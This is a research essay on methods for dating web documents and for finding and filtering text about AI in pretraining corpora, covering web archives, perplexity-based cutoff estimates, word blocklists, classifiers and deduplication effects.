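A web page can contain text added after its publication date, even when that date is accurate. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. They took 393 forecasting questions with known answers and searched Google for pages from before each question opened. A language model then checked the 38,879 results and found later information in 33% of them. The figure was above 46% for questions from 2021 and 2022, presumably because those pages had had longer to change. Results from DuckDuckGo were about as bad.

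One page was a database of missile tests, first published in 2017, that its owners updated through 2023. Another was a 2016 article whose text hadn't changed, but the site had added a list of related stories, including one about a launch in December 2023. A third page had a last-updated date of 2020 but included a reference to Finland joining NATO in 2023.

In the opposite error, a page looks older than some of its text. The figures probably overstate this problem for old writing about AI, because forecasting questions are about current news, and people update pages about the news, while a mailing-list post from 2004 hardly ever changes. The page around the post does change, though. A sidebar of current headlines next to a 1999 essay adds today's vocabulary to a document dated 1999. One remedy, used in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), is to remove the listed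 date and have a language model judge from the text alone whether the page describes later events.

### The first capture in a web archive

The Internet Archive has been copying web pages since 1996, and anyone can look up the copies in its Wayback Machine. The date of the earliest copy of an address is its first-capture date. Jesse Dodge and colleagues, and later Yanai Elazar and colleagues, used this method to date whole training corpora.

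An archive's first capture of a page comes after the page appeared, so dating the page by that capture makes it look younger than it is. The delay can be hours for heavily archived pages, more than a year for others, and sometimes far longer. *It's All About The Cards* discusses news articles from 2004 that an archive copied in 2014. SalahEldeen and Nelson also argue against relying on archives alone, because some hold back new copies for six to twelve months and many pages have no copy at all.

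Estimates of how many web pages have an archived copy depend heavily on where the sampled addresses come from. In *How Much of the Web Is Archived?*, Ainsworth, AlSum and colleagues (2012) checked 1,000 addresses from each of four sources in the winter of 2010–11.

| Where the addresses came from | Share with at least one archived copy |
|---|---|
| Delicious, a site for sharing bookmarks | 97.5% |
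| DMOZ, a directory that volunteers edited | 90.7% |
| Search engine results | 77.5% |
| Bitly, a service for shortening links | 35.2% |

The DMOZ figure overstates how much of the web is archived, because the Internet Archive used that directory to decide where to crawl. SalahEldeen and Nelson, who also worked on the study, later gave the study's range as 16 to 79%. The difference may come from search engines' temporary copies, which the original count included. All four samples had few copies from before 2000.

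More recent figures are lower but measure different things. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) looked up a million image addresses from a training dataset and found a first capture for 22.7%. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) estimates that a single crawl of German academic websites catches about 46% of the addresses it could reach, and that about 73% of addresses survive from one year to the next. A page that disappears before a crawler reaches it never gets a first-capture date.

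Another weakness of first capture is that it dates the address rather than the text. An old essay moved to a new site looks younger than it is, and a new essay put at an old address, such as the front page of a blog, looks older. SalahEldeen and Nelson describe a fix that Adam Jatowt and colleagues published in 2007. Their program split a page into pieces and searched the archived copies for the first one that contained each piece, starting with a copy from the middle of the sequence and then repeatedly halving the range. Even for a page with more than 23,000 copies, this takes under fifteen steps, so it is practical for a sample of pages, though hardly for billions.

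### Combining the clues

SalahEldeen and Nelson built a tool called Carbon Date that collects several traces of a page and keeps the earliest. It asked when someone first shortened the link on Bitly, when someone first tweeted it, when a web archive first copied the page, when Google crawled it, what the Last-Modified header reported, and when links to the page first appeared on other pages. In symbols, the estimate is

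estimated date = min(t₁, t₂, …, t₆)

If every trace of a page appears after the page itself, the earliest trace is the closest to the date the page was created. For the home page of one web-archiving project, the Last-Modified header gave April 2012, Bitly gave March 2011, Twitter gave November 2009, and the archives gave September 30, 2009, so the tool used the archives' date.

The two researchers tested Carbon Date on 1,200 pages whose dates they had established separately. It found some date for 910 of them, about 76%, and the exact day for 393, about 33%. Google supplied the closest date most often, followed by Twitter and then web archives, which supplied 17% of the closest dates.

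Those results are too optimistic for old text. Most of the test pages came from news sites, blogs and social media, where exact dates are easy to get and people share links within hours. Twitter started in 2006 and Bitly in 2008, so neither is useful for dating a page from 1999, and the tool has to rely mostly on the archives and the Last-Modified header. Taking the earliest date is also fragile, because one falsely early date, such as the first capture of an address that has since changed hands, makes the estimate wrong even if all the other dates are correct.

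### Dating by wording

When a page has no usable date, its words may still indicate when it was written. *It's High Time* (Piryani, Abdallah and colleagues, 2025) traces the basic method back to at least 2005. A researcher collects texts of known date, sorts them into periods, and counts how often each word occurs in each period. A program then assigns a new text to the period whose word counts make that text most probable. Later versions add grammar, word pairs and neural networks.

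Accuracy has improved, but from a low base. *Automatic Classification of Arabic Literature into Historical Eras* (2026) reviews the earlier work on English, in which a 2011 system cut the median error from 50 years to 23. In 2015, the best system in another test placed 73.3% of texts in the right 50-year interval. *Chronologic* (2026) describes a newer classifier, which its developers trained on 4,325 texts from 1700 to 2020. On texts from 1831 to 1930 that it had not seen, its error was 16.7 years for a single answer. (The score also rewards the classifier for being suitably sure of itself, so it is not a plain average of misses.)

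A classifier with an error of that size can tell Dickens from Hemingway but not 2004 from 2014. Vocabulary about AI has probably changed faster than English in general, so a classifier built for this subject might do better. Its errors could still go in either direction, and some are predictable. A recent history of "electronic brains" will look too old, while science fiction can look too new. In a 2015 contest to date newspaper text, one team found that its most precise clue was the years a text mentioned, but a novel from 1968 may mention only later years.

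Single words can be more useful than an overall score for setting the earliest date a page could have been written. An essay that discusses GPT-4 is not from 2009, even if its metadata has that date. But the absence of new terms is weak evidence that a page is old, because plenty of people writing in 2024 mentioned no recent system.

### Dating what a model has read

All these methods need the documents, which most companies don't publish. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, found a way to date a model's knowledge from the model alone. They used Wikipedia, which keeps its old revisions, so that anyone can fetch an article exactly as it stood on a chosen day. (*Continual Knowledge Updating in LLM Systems* (2026) does this with 13 articles about COVID-19, to keep later knowledge out of an experiment.)

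The test measures perplexity, or how surprised a model is by a text. It restates the average log-probability that researchers use to compare a model's replies:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

A perplexity of 10 means that the model's uncertainty about each token was, on average, the same as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Low perplexity means the text was easy to predict. A model trained many times on the March 2020 wording of an article should have lower perplexity on that wording than on the wording of 2017 or 2022.

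The procedure had four steps:

1. Take about 5,000 of the most edited articles and fetch one version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023.
2. Run the first 512 tokens of every version through the model and calculate the perplexity.
3. For each month, drop the highest and lowest 2.5% of the values and average the rest.
4. Rescale the averages to run from 0 to 1, because raw perplexities are not comparable between models, and find the month with the lowest value.

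Cheng and colleagues call that month the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. They first tested the method on a case where they knew the answer. The Pile, an open training corpus, includes a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020, counted three times. Models trained only on the Pile had a clear dip in perplexity at about March 2020. Perplexity was lowest at the same point for large and small models. In a separate test, a few hundred articles gave much the same result as 5,000.

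RedPajama's training corpus contains a full copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, yet the model was best at predicting article versions from mid-2019. Because the corpus is public, the researchers could look for the reason. For each article, they retrieved the ten closest matches in the corpus, kept those that differed from some version of the article by less than 20% of their length, and assigned each to the month whose version it most resembled. Over 80% of the Wikipedia documents they found were versions from before 2023.

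They identified two causes. First, new crawls contain a lot of old text. A 2023 Common Crawl archive includes versions of Wikipedia articles going back to 2016. Second, the software meant to remove duplicates misses near-duplicates. RefinedWeb, another corpus, excludes Wikipedia's own site, but copies from other sites got in, including two of the same article on the Qing dynasty with different footnote numbers. RedPajama has ten copies of an article about the actor Adam Sandler. The official 2023 copy of Wikipedia usually contributes each article once, so older copies outnumber the 2023 version.

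A developer's stated cutoff is therefore a poor guide to how old a model's knowledge is. If articles on artificial intelligence follow the general pattern, RedPajama's knowledge of them best matches the versions from three years before ChatGPT's release.

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) compares the perplexity method with one based on grammar, which gives models the opening "In [year] there" for years from 1950 to 2050 and measures the probabilities of past and future verbs. Over 13 models, two versions of the grammar test came within 0.85 and 0.75 years of the training cutoff on average, while the perplexity method was off by 2.71 years. The perplexity method is therefore a bad way to guess a cutoff, but Cheng and colleagues were measuring something else. They attribute much of the gap to the model's Wikipedia text being older than its cutoff.

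The method has a more serious limit for old writing about AI, because it needs many dated versions of the same text. A forum post from 2004 has only one version, so a model's perplexity on it can't be compared with its perplexity on other versions.

### One post, eight dates

The following example is invented. Someone writes to a mailing list about superintelligence on March 14, 2004. The Internet Archive copies the message's web page in 2005. The list's website later closes, and in 2012 an admirer puts all the messages on a new site. Somebody tweets a link to the new page in 2013, the Internet Archive copies it in 2014, and Common Crawl copies it in 2023.

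| Method | Date | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Crawl date | 2023 | 19 years late |
| Last-Modified, from a server that builds pages on request | 2023 | 19 years late |
| Address or metadata of the new page | 2012 | 8 years late |
| First capture of the new address | 2014 | 10 years late |
| Earliest trace of the new address, as in Carbon Date | 2013 | 9 years late |
| First capture of the original address | 2005 | 1 year late |
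| Wording, if the error is as large as in *Chronologic* | About 1987 to 2021 | Either way |
| Date line at the top of the message | 2004 | None |

Five of the eight methods put the post after 2010, and its wording isn't enough to date it. The first capture of the original address gives nearly the right date, but a program that has only the 2023 crawl can't identify that address. The text of the post contains the correct date, but a poorly written program could still extract the wrong one, because people who reply to a mailing list tend to quote earlier messages with their dates.

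### A 1968 novel in a 2021 article

Quotation raises a different difficulty, because every date can be correct. Suppose a 1,000-word magazine article from 2021 includes a 200-word passage from Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which came out in 1968. Which date counts depends on the question:

- **How much did people write about AI in each period?** The article counts as 2021. It is evidence of what somebody in 2021 thought worth quoting.
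- **Which period's words does the model learn from?** The 200 words count as 1968 and the other 800 as 2021, so the document has to be split.
- **Does the article belong in a corpus that stops at 2000?** It does not, since most of its sentences are later. The passage would be fine by itself.

Piryani and colleagues add the idea of focus time, the period a document is about. A 2013 article on the 2010 Academy Awards has a focus time of 2010. The focus time of Clarke's passage is 2001, which doesn't answer any of the three questions, though software that looks for years in the text might well pick it.

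The second question is the most important for a study of where models get their ideas about machines, and the hardest to answer at scale. Exact quotations are easy to match against a library of old books, but it is harder to match paraphrases, such as plot summaries and fan pages.

### A sensible order, and how to check it

The best methods are those that date the text itself, and the rest are better treated as limits than as dates. That suggests the following order for a corpus of web pages:

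1. Use a revision record or a date line attached to the individual post or article.
2. Failing that, use the page's metadata or a date in its address. Reject a date that is later than any copy of the page, and treat January 1 as meaning only the year.
3. Failing that, use a Last-Modified date, unless it falls within a few hours of the copy.
4. Otherwise, record the first capture of the oldest known address as a latest possible date, and the crawl date if there is no capture.
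5. Use wording to set an earliest possible date and to flag conflicts, such as a 2003 date on a page about chatbots that write essays.

For archived pages, *Focused Crawl of Web Archives to Build Event Collections* (2018) looks for a publication date in the page and uses the archived headers if that fails. Each date should be recorded with the method used to find it, so that "2014" and "2014 at the latest" aren't treated as equivalent.

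Someone then has to check the result by hand. Klimin, whose dates came almost entirely from the pages themselves, warns that they need an independent audit. A reasonable audit would draw 200 documents at random from those the program placed before 2010 and 200 from those it placed later. Two people would date each document without seeing the program's answer, and they could answer "impossible to tell." The sample must include pages without clear dates, since the clearly dated pages are the ones the program gets right.

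The audit can change the answer a great deal. Say that the program places 10% of a corpus before 2010. The readers agree with 95% of those dates, but find that 10% of the documents in the later group are really old. (These numbers are invented too.) The corrected share is

0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.185

So 18.5% of the corpus is from before 2010, almost twice the first estimate. With samples of this size, the true figure would probably be between 15 and 22%. The program was right nine times out of ten in the later group, but that group is so large that the mistakes in it contain almost as much old text as the entire earlier group.

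## How is text about AI found in a corpus and filtered out?

A document's date matters here only if the document is about AI. Researchers use software to find these documents because nobody can read hundreds of millions of web pages. A blocklist flags pages that contain particular words, while a classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to recognise a topic. Both make many mistakes, and a blocklist's mistakes depend on the age of the text because the words people use for thinking machines have kept changing.

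### Nine lists of words

Tice and colleagues wanted to compare a model trained on ordinary web text with one trained on text that contained almost nothing about AI. They wrote a blocklist by hand to filter out text about AI, and preferred to remove too much rather than too little.

| Category | Terms | Examples | Enough alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI terms | 151 | "LLM", "RLHF", "transformer" | Yes |
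| AIs in science fiction | 32 | "HAL 9000", "Skynet", "GLaDOS" | Yes |
| AI safety organisations | 29 | "MIRI", "Redwood Research" | Yes |
| AI companies | 9 | "OpenAI", "Anthropic", "DeepMind" | Yes |
| Intelligent entities | 128 | "AI", "robot", "autonomous system" | Only with a word from a category below |
| Negative verbs | 172 | "kills", "manipulates", "deceives" | Only with an entity |
| Negative adjectives | 112 | "dangerous", "misaligned", "evil" | Only with an entity |
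| Negative nouns | 19 | "goals", "consciousness" | Only with an entity |
| Existential risk | 33 | "existential risk", "extinction" | Only with an entity |

(RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method in post-training. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded.)

The filter removes any document that mentions OpenAI or one of 220 other terms even once, whatever its subject. The remaining 464 terms trigger removal only in pairs, so a page about a robot lawnmower stays in the corpus unless it also contains a word like "dangerous". The filter ignores capitalization and searches the whole document, so the two words can be pages apart and unrelated. A novel that mentions a robot once will almost certainly use one of the 172 negative verbs somewhere and be removed.

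To tune the list, the researchers labelled 529 documents. Most came from LessWrong, a collection of AI safety literature, and pages with science-fiction terms from DCLM, the web corpus they used for pretraining. Some had nothing to do with AI, some described it neutrally, and a few showed AIs behaving well. In the other 230, an AI or another intelligent non-human was misaligned or in conflict with people. They aimed to catch all 230 while flagging less than 10% of the training data.

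The final list flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data. Random documents from the rest of the corpus replaced the flagged text, so the model still trained on 500 billion pretraining tokens, but only 453.5 billion of them were unique.

### What the 9.30% contains

It would be easy to read 9.30% as the share of the web that is about AI. But it includes everything the list flagged by mistake. Two standard measures separate the errors. Precision is the share of flagged documents that really belong to the topic, and recall is the share of the topic's documents that the filter flags. They are related like this:

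precision = (share of corpus on the topic × recall) / share flagged

Suppose 2% of documents were about AI and the list caught them all. Since the list flags 9.3% of documents, its precision would be 0.02 / 0.093, or about 22%, and nearly four out of five flagged documents would be about something else. If 5% were about AI, precision would be 54%. The 2% and 5% are illustrative. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that they traded precision for recall, and they think a list like this is probably unsuitable for training production models.

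The filter probably also removed text unrelated to AI, because some of the terms that set it off most often have other meanings. "Transformers" can refer to electrical equipment or a film series. The top twenty terms also include "agents" with "risk", which could match text about insurance agents or infectious agents, and "MI" with "risk". "MI" presumably stands for machine intelligence, but it is the medical abbreviation for a heart attack and the postal abbreviation for Michigan. The researchers did find a good deal of biology and ecology among the flagged documents.

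One flagged document printed in the paper is a podcast transcript that is mostly an advertisement for a free course on networking. At the end, a guest says that humans would be in "genocidal conflict" with any other species as intelligent as they are. The paper's caption describes this as a conflict between humans and AIs, but the printed passage doesn't mention AI.

The filtered corpus lost a lot of ordinary text along with its AI discourse, and repeated some of what was left. These changes could explain part of any difference in how the two models behave.

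### Why catching all 230 would prove little

A designer can make a blocklist catch any fixed set of documents by adding a word from each one it misses. This list has 685 terms for 230 documents. A perfect score on those documents shows that the designers added terms until the list caught them all, but not how well it works on documents they never looked at.

A perfect score on 230 new documents about AI, drawn at random, would be good evidence that the filter misses very little text about AI. If the filter misses a share m of such documents, the chance that it catches 230 in a row is (1 − m)²³⁰, which drops below 5% once m is above 1.3%.

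The choice of documents makes this problem worse. The web pages in the sample came from a search for science-fiction terms, which would have missed any page about a menacing machine that used none of them. The other main sources were a forum that started in 2009 and a specialist literature with its own vocabulary. Very little of the sample could have tested whether the list works on the language people used in 1950 or 1985.

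### Old words for thinking machines

The paper prints example terms from each category, and the complete lists are in its code repository. The table gives predictions, based only on these examples, of how the blocklist would treat some older texts and two later ones.

| Text | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A 1946 newspaper report on an "electronic brain" | Missed | The printed terms don't include the phrase |
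| A 1950s report that a "robot" missile kills people | Flagged by mistake | "Robot" with "kills" |
| Asimov's "Runaround" (1942) | Flagged | "Robot" with almost any negative word |
| A passage of Clarke's *2001* that calls the computer "Hal" | Missed | The term is "HAL 9000" |
| A 1985 article about an "expert system" for diagnosing illness | Missed | No entity or negative word needed to describe it |
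| Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) | Flagged | "AI" with "goals" |
| Google's 2007 paper on "large language models" for translation | Flagged | The phrase is enough alone |
| A 2023 press release that names OpenAI | Flagged | The name is enough alone |

The list easily matches recent text, because almost anything written about AI since 2022 names a company or uses a phrase such as "large language model". Few of these terms existed before 2010. "Neural networks" and "machine learning" did, so the list should match many technical papers from the 1980s and 1990s. Most other old text can match only through the paired rule, which requires a negative word, so the list will find old stories about dangerous machines more easily than old stories about useful ones.

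That would badly distort a comparison of periods. Take 100 documents about thinking machines from before 2010 and 100 from after it, with hostile machines in 40 of each. Then give the list some plausible (but invented) success rates:

- For the older documents, it flags 90% of the hostile ones and 30% of the others. That makes 36 + 18 = 54 documents, of which 67% are hostile.
- For the newer documents, it flags 95% of the hostile ones and 90% of the others. That makes 38 + 54 = 92 documents, of which 41% are hostile.

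The two periods are identical, but the older one now looks much smaller and much more frightening.

Calm, old text about machines is the most likely to remain after filtering, so a model trained on the filtered corpus may get more of its ideas about AI from old writing than a model trained on unfiltered text does.

Present-day phrases are just as unreliable for finding text about AI in an older corpus. *Who Put the I in AI?* found no instances of "as an AI language model" in the 383 billion tokens of the Pile, which predates ChatGPT. The phrase does occur in Dolma v1.7, a newer corpus. Someone who searched only for chatbot phrases would greatly underestimate how much a model could learn about AI from the Pile.

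### Adding a classifier

A filter can use the word list only as a first step. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this for another subject, biology that might help someone make a biological weapon. Their pipeline works as follows:

1. A language model goes through 15,231 scientific papers on the subject and extracts specialist terms. It then checks that each term is relevant by itself.
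2. The researchers drop terms that are too common in ordinary biology papers, which leaves 6,178.
3. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the corpus without further review. This covers about 92% of the pretraining documents.
4. A classifier reads the others in chunks, and rejects a document if any chunk scores above a threshold. The classifier is a version of ModernBERT, a small language model, that learned the task from 198,184 labelled documents.

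The word list alone would have removed 9.36% of the midtraining documents. Adding the classifier lowered that to 4.96%, so the second step kept nearly half of the documents the list had flagged. Even when the researchers ran both steps on all the data, filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

Unlike the AI blocklist, this one was tested on documents set aside for that purpose. It caught 98% of the dangerous ones. Its precision was 58% on one test set and 44% on another that included web pages. Those figures don't apply to the web as a whole, because dangerous documents made up more than a third of the second set and are far rarer on the web.

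The classifier still made some odd mistakes, such as rejecting a news story about oil prices during the pandemic, a page on a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a question about how to protect computer code from copying. The threshold was very strict, at a probability of about 1%, and O'Brien and colleagues say that their filters probably have high false-positive rates. They had also worried that a classifier trained on scientific papers would fail on other kinds of writing, so they had a language model rewrite some of the papers as lectures, exams and articles. A classifier for AI discourse would similarly need examples from different periods, because one trained only on text from the 2020s may not recognise older terms such as "electronic brain".

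A high score can be misleading if the test is unsuitable. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, compared six ways of finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. On test documents written by a language model, the best method was to give Claude 3.5 Sonnet a written description of harmful content and ask it to judge each document by that description. This method had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.96 out of 1. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, scored 0.94.

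The researchers then pretrained models on filtered data. Filtering with the small model alone reduced the pretrained models' knowledge of such weapons. When the researchers added Claude's judgement as a second step, the filter no longer helped, and the models scored slightly higher on the weapons test than models trained without any filter. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web pages differed too much from the test documents. They also suggest filtering out research papers that describe how AIs could scheme or deceive. The same problem could easily arise there.

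A trained classifier is not necessarily more precise than a word list either. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes an audit of a harmfulness classifier from *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), which scores documents from 0 to 5. Claude Opus 4.6 regraded 975 web documents that the classifier had scored 5. It confirmed 2.7% of them as severe and judged 61% to be benign, including spam, source code and chemical safety data sheets. Severely harmful text is so rare that even with a modest false alarm rate, false alarms far outnumber the real cases, and the same would be true for AI discourse. The audit covered only documents scored 3 or higher, so it could not measure how much harmful text the classifier had scored lower.

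All these filters keep or remove whole documents, which is crude for something like the podcast transcript. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filter individual tokens instead, and find that this can work even with unreliable labels, given enough computation. This approach could separate a passage of Clarke's novel from the magazine article that quotes it.

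### Sorting by period, genre and framing

To compare old and new writing about AI, researchers have to sort the text as well as find it. A workable procedure could look like this:

1. Search with a separate word list for each period, and don't require a negative word. "Electronic brain", "expert system" and "seed AI" all belong on the older lists.
2. Let a classifier or a language model decide whether each document really describes a thinking machine. Test it on labelled documents from every period.
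3. Where a document quotes an older text at length, give the quotation its own entry.
4. Assign each entry to a period (before 2010, from 2010 to November 2022, or later), and keep those with no reliable date in a separate group.
5. Label it as fiction or non-fiction.
6. Label its framing as tool, servant, rebel, optimiser, person or none of these.
7. Have people check a sample from every combination of labels, and another from the documents that the software rejected.

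Software for the genre step already exists. *IdeaLens* (2026) uses about a million web documents labeled by format, such as creative writing, news article, personal blog or user review. Format isn't quite enough, because a review of *The Terminator* is non-fiction about a fictional machine and should have its own label. The documents are also labeled by whether a human or an AI wrote them, which is useful because a robot story that a chatbot wrote in 2024 is new text but may well have an old plot.

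Framing is harder to label. Readers need a definition of each label, such as that a servant takes orders and carries them out by itself, while a tool does nothing until somebody uses it. They also need to be allowed to choose more than one label, because HAL is both a rebel and a person. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) used software to group millions of newspaper articles and tweets into topics, then interviewed 57 AI professionals about them before deciding what the main framings were. One of the debates they identified ranges from AI as a passive tool to AI as a humanlike "digital mind", which matches two of the five labels here. Their texts date from 2018 to 2024, so their categories may not suit older writing, but grouping the "none of these" entries in the same way could reveal a framing that the five labels leave out.

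*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) gives a good example of how to check the labels. The study used a language model to label Reddit posts as positive, neutral or negative about a chatbot. The researchers then took 50 posts from each predicted class and compared the model's labels with the majority vote of human readers. A purely random sample might have contained very few posts from the rarest class. For a corpus divided into three periods, two genres and six framing labels, the same check would mean reading 1,800 entries, 50 for each of the 36 combinations. If readers agree with 45 of the 50 labels in one combination, the true rate of agreement is probably between 79 and 96%.

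As with the audit of dates, the readers' answers can then correct the totals:

corrected total for j = Σᵢ nᵢ × pᵢⱼ

Here nᵢ is the number of entries the software put in group i, and pᵢⱼ is the share of the checked entries from group i that readers moved to j (or left there, when i and j are the same). One of the groups must be the rejected documents. Suppose the documents correctly flagged by the earlier blocklist, which flags 9.30% of a corpus, make up 2% of the corpus. Readers check 1,000 of the unflagged documents and find that five are about AI. Since 90.7% of the corpus went unflagged, the list missed AI text equal to about 0.45% of the corpus, and its recall is 2 / 2.45, or about 82%.

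With only five such documents in the sample, the true recall could be from about 66 to 93%. The missed documents are also likely to be disproportionately old. People checking the filter by hand should therefore spend much of their time on the documents it rejected, and sample the older ones more heavily.

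## How much of a training corpus comes from each period, and how much from science fiction?

In the web corpora that researchers have dated, most pages first appeared after 2010. But these measurements cover all subjects, and no study appears to have repeated them for text about AI alone. Anyone who wants the shares for text about AI has to estimate them from figures collected for other purposes.

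### Dates for whole corpora

The clearest figures are for C4, a corpus of 365 million pages from the April 2019 Common Crawl archive. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) picked a million of its addresses at random and looked up when the Internet Archive first captured each one. The Internet Archive held about 65% of C4's addresses. Of those pages, 92% were first captured between 2011 and 2019, with a long tail going back 10 to 20 years before the crawl.

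Of the dated pages, 8% come from before 2011, which is 5.2% of all pages (0.65 × 0.08), or about 19 million documents. If every undated page were also that old, the share would be about 40%, but this is very unlikely, since archives have had more years to find old pages. First captures come late, though, so some of the 92% dated 2011 or later must be older than their dates suggest. For example, Google Patents supplies more text to C4 than any other website, and many of its documents are scans of paper originals, so a patent from 1950 can't have a first capture older than the website.

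Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, extended the method to more corpora, sampling 10,000 documents from each. They dated each document by its first capture or its entry into the corpus, whichever was earlier. RedPajama and OSCAR, another web corpus, consisted mostly of documents from the five years before September 2023. The other corpora had more from the early 2010s and before. Two collections of academic papers came with reliable dates, and some of those papers predate the internet.

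The same researchers suggest a cruder way to estimate a website's age. Sites have gradually moved from http to the encrypted https, so an http address is more likely to belong to an old site. In C4, 62.5% of addresses used https, compared with 87.6% in OSCAR. Some of that gap probably reflects when each corpus was crawled rather than when people wrote the pages.

Both studies are now out of date, because their corpora contain little or no text from after the release of ChatGPT. The most recent work, *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026), tracks three newer corpora year by year: FineWeb-Edu (2013 to 2025), Nemotron-CC (2013 to 2024) and DCLM (2013 to 2022). In all three, documents got longer, and the mix of topics moved further from that of 2013 nearly every year.

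These are the years when pages were crawled, not when they were written, and some of the drift comes from how the crawler worked. The sharpest change was in 2017, when the number of distinct websites doubled in FineWeb-Edu and tripled in the other two. That year, Common Crawl began adding addresses within two links of the million most popular sites.

To see whether the drift affects a model, Thomas and colleagues trained a small model on each year of each corpus and tested it on all the others. The further apart the two years were, the worse the model predicted the text. Models trained on earlier years also predicted later text worse than models trained on later years predicted earlier text. So even crawl years, which mix old and new writing, differ enough for a model to learn different things from them.

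They also ran a program that detects AI-written text on FineWeb-Edu and Nemotron-CC. The estimated probability that text was AI-written was flat until the end of November 2022 and then rose sharply. Four phrases that chatbots overuse, including "delve", "rich tapestry" and "as a large language model", followed the same pattern. The last phrase refers to AI, so some of the new machine-written text is also about AI.

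The Pew Research Center, an American polling and research organisation, ran an AI-writing detector on about 490,000 pages that Common Crawl had copied between January 2021 and July 2026, according to ChannelNews' *One In Three New Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Writing*. In a random sample of 10,000 pages from the July 2026 crawl, 10% showed significant signs of AI authorship. Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports* gives a figure of 35% for pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's launch.

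Those two percentages allow a rough estimate, which Pew doesn't seem to have made, of how many pages date from after ChatGPT's launch. If AI wrote 35% of the pages from after the launch and none from before it, and AI-written pages are 10% of the total, then pages from after the launch make up 0.10 / 0.35, or about 29%. This assumes that recent pages without a date are like recent pages with one. If the undated pages contain less AI writing, so that the rate for all recent pages is 20%, the share rises to 50%. Either way, at least half of what the crawler was copying in mid-2026 would be older than ChatGPT.

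### What changes the mix

A corpus is not a fair sample of what people wrote, and old text can gain or lose at several steps on the way.

Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* checked whether nearly a million pages from Common Crawl's archives for 2013 to 2023 still existed in October 2023. Of the pages in the 2013 archive, 38% were gone, compared with 8% of those in the 2023 archive and 25% over the whole period. These figures are conservative because Pew counted a page as gone only if the server returned one of nine definite error codes.

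Pew has no figures for pages from before 2013, which matter most for 1990s futurism. A loss of 38% in ten years is a little under 5% a year. At that rate, about a third of the pages from 2000 would still have been online in 2024. The true share could be higher, because pages seem to disappear fastest when they are young. About one in five pages from the 2021 archive had gone within two years.

A page that has disappeared from the web can still be in a corpus if Common Crawl copied it first. C4 uses only the April 2019 archive, so it has nothing that had disappeared by then, while a corpus built from every archive since 2013 includes pages that disappeared in 2014. Neither has a mailing list that closed in 2003, unless somebody moved the messages to a new site. The losses are probably uneven, because admirers have copied Vinge's 1993 talk and Bostrom's paperclip paper to many places, but few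 people would have bothered to copy an ordinary reply to either.

An old page that survives may be in the corpus many times. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) found that Common Crawl kept revisiting addresses whose content hadn't changed. How many of the extra copies remain depends heavily on how developers remove duplicates.

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, compared two ways of removing duplicates from 96 archives. Removing them across all the archives left 4 trillion tokens, while removing them only within each archive left 20 trillion. Models trained on the larger version did better, so the researchers kept that version. Text in it therefore appears about five times on average. A page that has been online since before 2013 could appear up to 96 times, but a page from late 2023 could appear only once or twice. Removing duplicates only within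 each archive thus favours old pages that stay online.

The experiment also indicates that old pages that last into later archives tend to be better than those that disappear. Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates working from the newest archive to the oldest, and by the time they reached 2013 they were discarding about 90% of the text because later archives also contained it. They trained one model on the text they kept and another on the text they discarded, and the model trained on the discarded text did better. The text found only in the 2013 archive was full of advertisements, lists of keywords and badly formatted pages.

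Other developers keep one copy of each document. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues removed exact duplicates within each archive, which cut the number of documents by 24%, and then across archives, which cut the rest by 43%. When developers keep the newest copy, the crawl dates make a corpus look much newer than it is. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a corpus built this way, in which less than 20% of the pages crawled around 2020 remained. Many of the removed pages were still in the corpus as copies with a later crawl date.

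**Upsampling.** After removing duplicates, developers may deliberately repeat some texts. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes a method called "rehydration", which removes duplicates and then uses the number of copies each text had to decide how often to repeat it. Elazar and colleagues note that the Pile counts film subtitles one and a half times. Subtitles can include lines spoken by machines in films, so a model can learn from that dialogue directly rather than through a novel or review.

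Upsampling recent text could reduce the share of old text in future training corpora. Thomas and colleagues found that models trained on only the most recent five years of FineWeb usually predicted the next year's web text better than models trained on everything up to the same date. They suggest that developers keep old data but sample it less as it ages.

Quality filters seem to treat crawl years alike. Thomas and colleagues found that the average quality scores in FineWeb-Edu and DCLM hardly changed from one crawl year to the next. But each crawl year contains text of many ages, so this doesn't show that the filters treat old writing fairly.

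C4 deletes every line that doesn't end in a full stop or similar mark, a rule that looks especially bad for old forums. On modern pages, where a line is usually a whole paragraph, this removes menus and buttons. But email programs in the 1990s broke lines after about 70 characters, so most lines of a message ended mid-sentence. If an archive of the Extropians list kept those line breaks, C4 would have deleted most of each message and then thrown out any message with fewer than five sentences left. Penedo and colleagues found that the rule alone removed about 30% of tokens from a 2019 crawl, but nobody appears to have checked how much of that was old email.

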